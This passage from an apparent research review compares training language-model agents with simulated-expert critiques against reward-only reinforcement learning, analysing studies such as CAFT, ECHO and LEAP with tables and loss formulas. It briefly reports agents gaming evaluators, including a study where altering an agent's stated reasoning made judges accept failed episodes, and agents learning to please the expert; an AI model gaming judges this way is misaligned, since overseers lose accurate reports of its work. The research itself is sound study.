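| 20% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10% | about 0% |

The second rule withdraws help much sooner. This seems reasonable if critiques mainly supply first successes, since the agent can learn something from rewards alone once a group contains a success. The first rule makes more sense if critiques also speed up learning on tasks the agent sometimes gets right.

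Fading out the expert's critiques as the agent succeeds has an advantage over fading them on a timetable, because it treats each task separately. An airline agent might handle business tickets well after a day of training and still fail almost every uninsured economy cancellation. If the expert were removed after a fixed number of updates, the agent would keep getting critiques on business tickets after it had learned to handle them, and would lose critiques on economy cancellations while it still needed them.

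If help ends too early, the agent goes back to groups in which every attempt fails. The toy agent needed three or four distillation steps to raise its probability of reading the rules to between 15% and 30%, where most groups would contain both successes and failures and the agent could learn from rewards alone. Real agents need far more steps, but the time to withdraw help still depends on their unaided success rate, and the mentored rate is a poor indicator of that.

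In early experiments by Shi and colleagues, the agent reflected on every attempt, including successful ones, so this help did not decrease as the agent improved. Training became unstable, and the agent generalised less well. Some reflections on successes contained shortcuts that worked only for that puzzle. Early in training, second attempts and reflections also dominated the updates, so the agent got too little practice under test conditions. Restricting reflections to failures fixed both problems.

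Helping an agent for too long can also hide a lack of progress. Song and colleagues' ordinary GRPO agent seemed to be training well if one looked only at its second answers.

Critiquing only failed episodes has a weakness, because the expert sees only the failures that the verifier detects. If the airline agent skips the fare rules but the customer happens to hold a business ticket, the episode still passes, so the agent gets no critique and training reinforces the habit. An expert who also commented on successful episodes could catch this, but Shi and colleagues had to abandon that arrangement. A compromise would be to critique failures and only those successes in which the agent skipped a required check, which a program could detect from its tool-call record.

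## Does mentoring beat reward alone when other things are equal?

Agents trained with either RL from Text Feedback or Experiential Reinforcement Learning outscored agents trained with reward-only GRPO, even without critiques at test time. This doesn't show that the critiques themselves caused the gains. In RL from Text Feedback, for instance, some of the gain may have come from the much larger critic's knowledge.

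### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The mentored agent and the reward-only agent should start from the same model, practise on the same tasks and then be tested without the expert. They should also use the same amount of computation, which is harder to arrange. Researchers usually match the number of training steps or rollouts, but this leaves out the computation used to run the expert.

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 31-billion-parameter expert therefore uses nearly eight times as much computation to read a whole rollout as a four-billion-parameter agent uses to produce it. Eight mentored rollouts take as much computation as about 70 attempts by the agent alone.

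Take again the agent that succeeds 2% of the time alone and 20% of the time with critiques. Critiques raise its chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 15% to 83%, but 70 attempts alone would raise it to 76%. So critiques can look hugely better at equal rollouts and only slightly better at equal computation. (This ignores the cost of the updates and of running the environment.)

For a fair comparison, both methods should also draw on the same information. If the expert reads the reference solution, the mentored agent learns partly from that solution, so the agent it is compared with should receive the solution in some other form, such as a correction or a demonstration. The verifier often uses the same solution, but it gives the agent only a pass or fail result.

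Because training involves chance, one run per method can mislead, so researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds.

A good comparison also needs a control critique that is fluent but uninformative. Critiques give the agent more text to work with and often a second attempt, and either might help regardless of what the critique says. For the airline agent, a real critique written about a different customer would be a stronger control than a generic reminder to check its work.

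None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but each holds some of them fixed.

### Explaining a mistake or just correcting it

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent learns more from an explanation of its mistake than from the right action alone. Their method is critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT).

1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times without help.
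2. The expert, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step of the recorded episodes. It has privileged information, such as the reference actions and the grading criteria. The prompt tells it to pass a step when in doubt.
3. For each mistake, the expert writes one sentence on what was wrong, in the first person, followed by the action the agent should have taken.
4. The training example keeps the mistake in the agent's context and adds a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged it. The agent learns to write the critique and then the corrected action. Where the expert approved a step, the agent learns to repeat what it did.

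The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y)} w(q,y) \, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

where q is the context, y is the text the agent should produce, and the weight w is 1 for flagged steps and 0.1 for approved ones. In the airline example, q would contain the booking, the unchecked cancellation and the coach's message. The target y would be a sentence such as "I cancelled without checking the fare rules", followed by a refusal.

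The agent therefore learns to write critiques rather than follow them, much as in Song and colleagues' feedback modelling. The expert reviews finished episodes, so this isn't in-episode mentoring. At test time nobody flags anything, so the agent is never in the situation in which it learned to explain itself. Zeng and colleagues don't establish why this training should improve its actions. The approved steps seem to be necessary, since one agent's score fell from 60.3% to 53.2% without them.

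The researchers compared several ways of using the same rollouts and annotations. They tested on 60 unseen airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 100 unseen WebShop requests.

| Agent and test | Untrained | Correction, mistake deleted | Correction, mistake kept | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ² | 24.5% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
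| Gemma 4 E4B, τ² | 42.4% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, τ² | 65.1% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ² | 47.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1% | 59.2% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1% | 59.6% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

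The full method beat ordinary training on corrections (the "mistake deleted" column) in all eight settings, by 8.4 percentage points on average. The gain for Nemotron on WebShop was 27.3 points, and without that setting the average is 5.6. Half of the gains are below 3.5 points, and the researchers report no error bars or repeated training runs. The sample of 60 test tasks is also small. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a single score could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.5 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Testing both agents on the same tasks removes some of this error from the comparison. Still, gains in all eight settings would be unlikely if the critiques had no effect.

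Critiques without corrections also beat corrections without critiques in all eight settings, by 5.0 points on average when both versions kept the mistake in view. This is surprising because the critique-only agent never trained on the right action for the steps it got wrong. But a critique often implies the correction. For example, an agent that learns to write "I searched without the requested colour" needs little more help to fix the search. Adding corrections to the critiques still improved the score in six of the eight settings.

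When Gemma 4 31B was the agent, it was also its own expert. It gained 4.3 points on τ² and 7.9 on WebShop over its untrained scores. These gains can't have come from a stronger teacher, but they could have come from the privileged information.

Zeng and colleagues tested the importance of that information on τ² by withholding it from the expert for the three smaller agents. Their scores fell by 12.4, 7.4 and 2.6 points, an average of 7.5. Without it, the two small Gemma agents scored 34.2% and 44.7%, lower than with privileged corrections and no critiques. For these agents, the expert's privileged information mattered at least as much as its critiques, while detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake mattered less.

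Other uses of the expert sometimes worked better than critiques alone. On τ², the small Gemma agents did slightly better imitating Gemma 4 31B's own episodes (50.4% and 53.8%) than learning from critiques, and better still with a mixture of the two (53.7% and 60.1%). Nemotron did best with critiques alone. On WebShop, imitation left all three agents below their untrained scores, at between 15% and 19%, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything.

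### How much of the help remained

Zeng and colleagues also let the expert intervene during the test, replacing each flagged action with a corrected one. The last column below shows the gain from training divided by the gain from having the expert present, to compare what a trained agent keeps with the help an untrained agent gets.

| Agent and test | Untrained, alone | Untrained, with expert | Trained, alone | Share of gain kept |
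|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ² | 24.5% | 66.7% | 46.6% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ² | 42.4% | 71.4% | 52.1% | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ² | 47.8% | 77.9% | 60.3% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1% | 80.0% | 62.6% | 54% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 81.0% | 58.9% | 61% |

No agent could be expected to keep all of the gain without the expert, who knew the reference answer to each test task. But the gap between scores with and without the expert is large enough that a score with the expert present is a poor measure of what the agent has learned.

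The trained agents needed fewer corrections per episode. For Nemotron on WebShop, the number fell from 6.0 to 2.7. But all three trained agents did worse on WebShop with the expert present than the untrained agents had, at 68% to 75%. The researchers suggest that training removed the mistakes the expert catches and left the ones it misses.

### Critiques before rewards

Besides comparing CAFT with other ways of learning from an expert, Zeng and colleagues ran one experiment comparing it with reward-only training. They ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ² with Nemotron from three starting points: the untrained model, a model trained on the expert's demonstrations, and the CAFT model. On unseen tasks, the run from the CAFT model finished about 5 points above the other two, and it took about 60 steps to match the best score of the run from the untrained model. The run from the demonstration-trained model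 earned more reward during training than the run from the untrained model but did no better on unseen tasks.

In the main comparison, the CAFT model was 12.5 points ahead of the untrained one before any GRPO. Training with rewards seems to have closed more than half of that gap, and it is unclear whether longer training would have closed the rest.

The 60 training steps don't include annotation, but by a rough estimate CAFT still took less work overall. Each GRPO step used 512 episodes, so the 240 steps saved amount to about 123,000 episodes, and Gemma 4 31B also played the customer in each one. The annotated set appears to have had 1,664 episodes of at most 40 steps each, which would mean at most about 67,000 expert reviews.

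A more serious problem is that the reward-only agent never saw the reference actions in any form. GRPO starting from the corrections-only model would have used the same information and isolated the effect of the critiques, but the researchers don't report such a run. They also tested only one model, the one for which critiques had already beaten demonstrations on this benchmark. Caddie's gain on an agent already trained by reward is some evidence that critiques can also help after reward training, though only while the expert is present.

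### Real feedback about the wrong person

In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a product recommendation agent to predict a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. The study has a reward-only arm, repeated runs and a good control critique. The simulated expert plays the shopper, so its only expertise is knowing that person's taste. It reads the shopper's past ratings and the reasons behind them, along with other people's reviews of the recommended item, then writes a rating and a short review.

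In one example, a reader of *The Hobbit* and the Harry Potter books gets a recommendation for *Twilight*. The simulated reader gives it two out of five and asks for "less romance and more adventure". The agent then suggests *The Lightning Thief*. GRPO trains the agent on both recommendations together, as if the agent had made them without feedback, and weights improbable tokens the same way Critique-GRPO does. The simulated reader is not used at test time.

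The reward-only agent started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same number of candidate recommendations. The table gives the share of cases in which the real next purchase was among the agent's top ten suggestions, averaged over five seeds.

| Products | Reward only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and accessories | 4.77% | 5.25% |
| Baby products | 2.47% | 2.79% |
| Books | 5.87% | 6.23% |

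These are relative gains of 6% to 13%. With only the top five suggestions counted, there was no gain on books.

On the phone data, Chen and colleagues replaced the feedback with reviews of the same item from the viewpoint of a different, randomly chosen shopper. These reviews were fluent and on topic but unrelated to the actual shopper, and the agent did worse with them than with no feedback. Feedback that said only "I like it" or "I do not like it" did about as well as no feedback. The gain therefore came from accurate reasons, not from extra text or a second attempt.

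Each training step took 1.47 times as long with mentoring, but the reward-only agent needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach one particular level of reward, so mentoring reached that level about 1.3 times as fast. The information wasn't equal, however, because the simulator used reviews that the reward-only agent didn't have. Each episode was a single recommendation, so the experiment doesn't test whether critiques help find the faulty step in a long task.

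### An expert on call

*Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, a hackathon project, comes closest to comparing in-episode mentoring with reward alone. Its agent, Qwen3-4B, performs tasks such as creating a workflow with a given name in simulated web applications that have about 35 tools each. It can call an expert, GPT-5.1, up to three times per task. The expert sees the verifier's code, which specifies exactly which final database state counts as success. It replies with a plan that names the tools and the values to enter, so its advice is closer to a correction than to a critique.

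The project trained the agent with GRPO on 53 tasks, with 128 rollouts per step, and compared four arrangements.

With no expert, average reward rose from −0.80 to just above zero in 29 steps. At first, 92% of rollouts failed because the agent wrote its tool calls in the wrong format.

With the expert always available, reward was 0.36 to 0.51 higher over the first 17 steps. But the agent got into the habit of asking for help before trying anything.

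Next, the project gave half of the rollouts access to the expert and added a reward bonus for finishing without help. This produced 3.4 times as many completed tasks as the baseline in the first five steps, but the baseline overtook it by step 16. The project attributes this to format errors, which still occurred in 85% to 87% of the unaided rollouts, so the agent learned almost nothing from half of each batch.

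The last arrangement reduced access to the expert as the agent made fewer format errors. Six of every eight rollouts had access while more than 70% of rollouts contained format errors, four had access when between 40% and 70% did, and two had access below that. The prompt included an instruction to try first, and the agent earned a reward of 2.0 for finishing alone, 1.3 for asking after an error and 0.8 for asking immediately. The agent completed the task in 7 of 128 rollouts at step 1 and 57 of 128 at step 29.

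The size of this improvement is uncertain because the project's tables report different results for the baseline. One table lists 22 completions at step 29 and a final reward of +0.05. Another lists a peak of about 5 completions and a reward that was never positive. The adaptive schedule therefore beat the baseline by a factor of either 2.6 or 11, and the project's claim of a tenfold improvement uses the lower baseline.

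The reported rewards are also hard to reconcile with the project's published reward scale. At step 23, the project reports 51 completions, 43% format errors and an average reward of 0.824. On that scale, the average could have been at most about 0.38, even if the agent had finished all 51 tasks alone. The language-model judge, which did part of the scoring, may have added rewards that the scale leaves out.

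The final 57 completions, at step 29, may include some from rollouts with access to the expert, which made up a quarter of the batch (32 of 128). The success rate of the unaided rollouts was therefore between 26% (25 of 96, if all 32 aided rollouts succeeded) and 59% (57 of 96, if none did). Even 26% is above the higher baseline figure of 17%, which suggests that the agent learned something it could use alone. But this is a single step of one run, on tasks the agent had practised, and the project reports no results on the 29 tasks it set aside for validation.

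The schedule, prompt and rewards all differ from the earlier arrangements, so it is also unclear which change helped. The agent never fully stopped asking first, making 1,115 such requests over the run and only 272 after an error. Much of what it learned was how to format a tool call, which is an inefficient use of an expert with the answer key.

### Should the critic write text or give a score?

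A critic can be useful without an answer key, and its judgement can be a number or text. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two forms of judgement without giving the critic any privileged information. One model plays both agent and critic, with different prompts.

At each step, the agent proposes an action. The critic predicts in a few sentences what will happen next, judges whether the action was the best one, and suggests an improvement if it wasn't. The agent then revises its action and trains to choose the revised action in the original situation, without the critique.

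After the environment responds, a slowly changing copy of the model writes a new prediction that takes the response into account. The critic learns to make the same prediction without seeing the response. Numerical critics learn similarly, by adjusting each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate that follows it.

In one retail episode, a customer named Sofia Thomas wanted to make a couple of exchanges, and the agent was about to submit the first. The rules allow only one modification per order. The critic predicted that a second change would fail, and the revised action was to ask her whether she wanted to change anything else.

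The method was compared mainly with GRPO and with PPO, another reinforcement learning method, which learns to predict future reward and uses the prediction to reduce noise. Another variant used the text critic only to rank several proposed actions, and the agent trained on the best-ranked one without revising it. All scores are averages over three runs.

| Agent and test | PPO | GRPO | Text critic, ranking only | Text critic, with revision |
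|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard mathematics | 52.3% | 52.5% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 Questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ-bench retail | 31% | 32% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ-bench airline | 14% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B, hard mathematics | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| QwQ-32B, 20 Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| QwQ-32B, τ-bench retail | 52% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
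| QwQ-32B, τ-bench airline | 41% | 39% | 36% | 43% |

With revision, the text critic beat both reward-only methods on every multi-step task. On mathematics, where the agent gives its whole answer at once, it helped only the smaller model. Its lead was also smaller with the larger model. On retail tasks, it led GRPO by 10 points with the smaller model and PPO by 4 points with the larger one. The airline tasks test transfer, because the agents had trained only on retail tasks.

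The ranking column shows that in 20 Questions, ranking alone produced most of the improvement, so the critic's suggestions added little. In retail, ranking did no better than PPO, and the agent improved only when it could act on the suggestions. Because a numerical critic can also rank actions, the retail result is better evidence for the value of text feedback.

Hong and colleagues also checked how well each kind of critic predicted success on τ-bench. They used a separate model to turn each critique into a probability, then measured how much of the variation in results that probability explained. A numerical critic trained on the same retail episodes explained 41% of the variation on retail tasks and 28% on airline tasks, compared with 33% and 26% for the text critic. The numerical critic was the better predictor, as one might expect given that it was trained only to predict, but the text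 critic produced the better agent.

The comparison fixes the number of updates but not the amount of computation. The text method generates a prediction, a critique and a revision for every action, although it can need as few as a ninth of the episodes on τ-bench because it also learns from failures. It is also less stable. All the training runs eventually collapsed to a score of zero as the model lost the ability to follow its prompts, and the researchers stopped training before this became noticeable. Extra penalties prevented the collapse but didn't significantly improve the final scores.

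Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, made a similar comparison but kept the critic during testing. At each step, the agent, Llama-3-8B, proposed five actions. Then either a numerical scorer picked the best one, or a text critic commented on all five and the agent wrote a final action. The text critic was another Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on critiques that GPT-4 had written with access to a reference episode. The scores below are averages over WebShop, ScienceWorld (a text game of school science experiments) and TextCraft (a crafting game).

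| Help at each step | Original agent | Agent fine-tuned on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Numerical scorer | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| The agent's own critiques | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained critic's critiques | 61.4 | 62.2 |

For the original agent, trained critiques added 48.8 points and the numerical scorer added 11.0. The paper's text gives smaller gains, 42.89 and 5.09, which don't match its table. The scorer could only choose among the five proposals, which is a serious limit when all five are bad.

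After the agent had learned from demonstrations, the text critic's lead over the scorer shrank to 6.1 points, nearly all from ScienceWorld. The two tied on TextCraft. On WebShop, the text critic led by less than a point, and the agent did slightly better without either. The text critic therefore helped most when the agent didn't yet have good actions to choose from.

Yang and colleagues then trained the agent over three rounds, partly on successful episodes and partly on examples of following critiques. It scored 74.2 with the critic present. An agent trained only on its own successes scored 58.2 without a critic, so the 16-point difference reflects both what the agent learned and the help it got from the critic. Leaving out the examples of following critiques lowered the first-round score from 68.5 to 50.4, again with the critic present, which suggests that much of the training had taught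 the agent to use its critic.

### Tasks without a verifier

No program can check the answer to an open-ended task, such as writing advice or an essay. The reward then comes from a language model, as the feedback does, so it loses its usual advantage of being hard to dispute. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) directly compares reward with mentoring on such tasks. The same feedback model reads the same answer with the same rubric, a list of criteria that the answer should meet. It acts either as a judge, giving a single score for reinforcement learning, or as a coach, writing lessons that guide the agent's training.

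This design holds the expert's knowledge and the grading criteria fixed, so a difference in results can't come from a better-informed coach. It doesn't remove mistakes that the judge and coach share. For example, if the model is biased toward long answers, both could train the agent to write them, and a similar model grading the final test might score them highly.

*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trains the coach itself, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. The agent answers, the coach extracts lessons from the attempt, and the agent answers again. The agent's second answers were better with the trained coach than with the untrained one, both on mathematics and on text games and instruction-following tasks that the coach hadn't trained on. Coaching skill therefore seems to carry over from tasks with a verifier to other kinds of task. But the agent wrote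 the scored answers with the coach's lessons in view, so the scores measure the quality of the coaching. Testing the agent without an expert would require scoring its first answers after training.

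## How do a simulated expert's critiques mislead the agent?

Critiques helped on average in most of these comparisons, but some experts did harm, such as the prompted critics that lowered success in Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments. A critique can be false, rely on facts the agent can't see, or address mistakes the agent no longer makes. The agent may also learn to please the expert instead of doing the task, or fail to use good advice.

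### False critiques

An expert can invent a fault, overlook a real one or blame the wrong step. In code review, at least, current models invent faults much more often than they overlook them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models 114 pairs of chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Both designs in a pair had the same specification, but only one passed its tests. The models judged each design separately, without running it. They rejected 24% of the correct designs (325 cases) and accepted 4% of the faulty ones (59 cases).

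Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of the correct designs, while GPT-4.1 rejected 59%. Reviewers often misapplied the rules of the language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification. More detailed instructions may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they can lead models to report more faults in correct code.

Half of Mahmud's designs were faulty, whereas most steps in an agent's episode are probably fine, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and one mistake. An expert with the average error rates above would flag the mistake 96% of the time, but would also flag about 4.5 correct steps. More than four in five of its critiques would be false. With Claude Haiku 5.5's error rates, about one in four would be. (Reviewing an airline agent's tool calls may be easier or harder than reviewing chip designs, so these figures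 are only illustrative.)

A correct verdict can also come with a false reason. This wouldn't matter if the agent received only the verdict as a reward, but with a critique it learns from the reason too. When Mahmud's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty design, they named the real fault 94% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explaining only 41% of them.

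Finding the faulty step in a long episode is even harder. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three recent models read failed episodes and identify the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. On 184 episodes from the Who&When benchmark, the models found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases when they judged the whole episode at once, though 46% to 47% of their answers were within one step of it. The researchers' own method, which first maps how each step uses earlier results, found the exact step in 49% to 53%.

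The same models found 68% to 72% of the faulty steps on a second benchmark, whose creators had planted the errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot. Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 real faults in 504 reviews, and 9 artificial faults in another 504 reviews of the same chip designs. Tests with planted errors therefore probably make critics look better than they are.

An agent's account of its own work can also sway the expert. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the agent's stated reasoning made judges accept many more failed episodes.

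False feedback can be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave tool-using agents accurate results, no results, or misleading results shuffled in from elsewhere. On two sets of questions, the agents did best with accurate results and worst with misleading ones. These were tool results rather than critiques, but an agent that has learned to rely on an expert is vulnerable to the same harm.

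During training, false critiques show up when the agent gets a task right on its first attempt and wrong on its second. If the method trains the agent only on successful attempts, the verifier removes the episodes that a false critique ruined, but not those where the agent followed a false critique and still succeeded. Suppose the airline's expert invents a rule that the agent must ask for a passport number before discussing a refund. The agent asks for the number, correctly refuses the cancellation and gets a reward of 1, so training teaches it to ask a pointless question. Feedback modelling and CAFT are more exposed to false critiques because they train the agent to write the critique itself, including any false claims.

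One easy remedy is to have the expert reason before it gives a verdict. Mahmud's default format asked for the verdict first. When he reversed the order and told the models to trace the design step by step, three of the weaker reviewers improved by 11 to 16 percentage points. Reversing the order alone added 8 points on average, while the instruction to trace the design did not help when the verdict still came first. Once a model had written "buggy", it rarely changed its verdict. Models that already reasoned at length gained little from the new format.

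Asking the same model several times doesn't help, because its errors are systematic. In Mahmud's test, 93% to 94% of designs got the same verdict all five times. Even different reviewers can share a mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case where more than 80 agents, some of them told to argue against the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw that a single practical test showed didn't exist.

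### Advice based on hidden facts

Critiques can also mislead even when they are true. Suppose the airline's gold members can change a flight for free, while basic members pay a fee. The two tiers are equally common, and the agent can look up a customer's tier with a tool. The expert already has this information, so it tells the agent to waive the fee for gold members and charge it for basic ones.

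The agent follows the advice and the verifier returns 1 every time, so the episodes look ideal for training. But once the researchers delete the advice from the prompts, the agent can't tell the gold episodes from the basic ones. If p is its probability of waiving the fee, the average distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln p - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln (1-p)$$

This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so further training can't lower it. The agent has learned to guess, and it guesses wrong for half of its customers.

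The agent also learns not to look up the tier. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert who already knows a fact never demonstrates how to find it. If the agent looked up the tier 30% of the time before training and guessed the rest of the time, it was right 65% of the time. After training, it no longer looks up the tier and is right 50% of the time, even though every training episode succeeded.

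The general result is that the agent learns the average of what the expert would do across the possible hidden facts:

$$\pi^*(a \mid z) = \sum_r P(r \mid z) \, \pi^E(a \mid z, r)$$

where z is everything the agent can see, r is the hidden fact and $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this "policy averaging". *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version for language models that learn from copies of themselves with a reference solution in view. Starting from partial answers that had led to failure, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a correct answer in 77% of cases with the reference and 37% without it. An unrelated reference gave 32%. The extra 40 points are what makes such a teacher attractive, but they come from information that the agent won't have.

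Some hidden facts do no lasting harm. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that an agent can eventually match the expert if its own history reveals the hidden fact, it can recover from its early mistakes, and it trains on situations that it reaches itself. If the airline's software displayed the tier whenever the agent opened a booking, the expert's advance knowledge would matter little. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, similarly treats privileged information as safe if the agent can reconstruct it from what it sees at test time, and harmful if the agent has to assume or memorise it.

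### Limiting what the expert reveals

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, let the expert use hidden facts but restrict it to advice that the agent could have worked out. Their method, LEAP, works like this:

1. The agent learns the basics from demonstrations and then attempts tasks alone.
2. The expert, GPT-4o, reviews the failed episodes with privileged information, such as the location of every object in an ALFWorld house.
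3. It rewrites the agent's reasoning and actions. Its prompt forbids it to reveal the privileged information.
4. The agent trains on the rewritten steps, with only its own history in view, and the cycle repeats.

In one episode, the agent searched drawers for a mobile phone that was on a desk. The simulated expert had access to the phone's location, but wrote that phones are often on desks and that searching desks first would be more efficient. The agent can apply this advice in a house it has never seen.

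Choudhury and Sodhi prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H \, (\epsilon + \gamma)$$

where J is the total reward over an episode of T steps, H is the most that one wrong action can cost, and γ is the imitation error that more training would remove. The remaining term, ε, is the average distance between the expert's choices and those of the best policy that sees only the agent's history. One measures this distance by adding up the differences in probability over all actions, so it can be at most 2. For the membership tiers, it averages at least 1 whatever the agent does. More privileged information raises the expert's own reward, J(π^E), but also tends to raise ε.

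The best expert is therefore a compromise. For a practical version, Choudhury and Sodhi propose to score each piece of advice by

$$\pi^E(a \mid s) \times \pi^E(a \mid h)^\lambda$$

where s includes the hidden facts, h is the agent's history, and λ sets how much the expert should favour advice that it would also have given without the facts. Suppose that an expert who knows the customer is gold recommends waiving the fee with probability 0.90, looking up the tier with probability 0.08 and charging with probability 0.02. Without that knowledge, it would recommend the look-up with probability 0.90 and each of the others with probability 0.05. With λ = 1, the look-up gets 61% of the total score and waiving gets 38%. (The exact solution to their constrained problem also takes the square root of each product when λ = 1, which lowers the look-up's share to 52%.) If the informed expert never considers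 the look-up, no value of λ will bring it back.

They couldn't compute these scores because GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available, so they relied on the prompt. They tested five prompts, each telling the expert to use more of the privileged information than the last, and trained the agent for one round with each. The agent went from 65.7% on ALFWorld to 73.1% with the most cautious expert and 91% with the middle one, but fell to 5.2% with the most explicit one. That expert chose correct actions but justified them with facts the agent couldn't know.

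With the usual prompt, the agent reached 91.8% without help after three rounds, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4o working without the privileged information. An agent whose expert was a copy of itself with that information also reached 91.8%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from the hidden facts. Zeng and colleagues' experiments without such facts showed that withholding them altogether would be wasteful. But a prompt is an uncertain safeguard, because the expert may not follow it or be able to judge what the agent could have known.

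This failure is easy to miss during training because the agent often improves at first. *DOPD* (2026) reports small early gains when only the teacher sees privileged information, followed by a late decline in which the agent's choices become much less varied. The averaging result instead predicts more uncertainty, as with the agent that guesses 50/50, so the variety of the agent's choices isn't a reliable warning sign. The number of checks the agent makes when it works alone is a better one. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distilling from hidden context can suppress verification and self-correction in models that reason at length.

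Newer remedies change the training instead of the advice. *DAPD* (2026) gives both sides of the comparison a complete answer and finds that this prevents most of the harm even with the same teacher, which suggests that the difference in information caused the harm, rather than a poor teacher. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher to behave in ways that suit what the learner can observe, though its experiments use simulated control tasks instead of written critiques.

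### Advice for mistakes the agent no longer makes

An agent's mistakes change as it learns, so advice that was useful early in training may later be redundant. At first, the airline's expert might mostly explain how to call the look-up tool. Once the agent can do that, its remaining failures might come from misreading the insurance clause, and more explanation of the tool won't fix them.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's mistakes change during training. They collected failures from early, middle and late training, had another model describe the cause of each, and compared the descriptions. The typical causes shifted substantially on a shopping task and a search task. They also shifted on household chores and science experiments, but some kinds of mistake persisted throughout.

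Their method, ECHO, trains the expert and the agent together:

1. The agent attempts a task and receives a score $s_0$ between 0 and 1.
2. The expert reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again from the start, once with each critique, and each new attempt receives a score $s_r$.
4. GRPO updates the agent towards the better new attempts and the expert towards the critiques that led to them.

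The expert's reward is

$$r_c = \ln \frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

This gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the expert 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without this weighting, the expert would have little reason to look for small faults in a nearly perfect attempt. (It should make no difference on tasks with only pass or fail, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.)

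| Model and task | Reward-only GRPO | ECHO with a frozen expert | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
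| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

With both models, agents trained with the frozen expert scored about one point lower on average than agents trained without an expert. Nearly all of this drop came from SciWorld, the science experiments, where the agents scored 9 to 11 points lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on irrelevant advice.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness. The expert began as an ordinary copy of the agent's base model, so the frozen expert apparently never learned to write critiques and may have been poor from the start. The training curves give better evidence, at least for WebShop, where the agent with the frozen expert did well early on and then fell behind. Caddie offers a cleaner comparison. On questions with attached passages, the expert trained for an earlier version of the agent helped the improved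 agent far less than a newly trained expert did.

The critiques from ECHO's expert also became more specific over training. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, and the share that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%.

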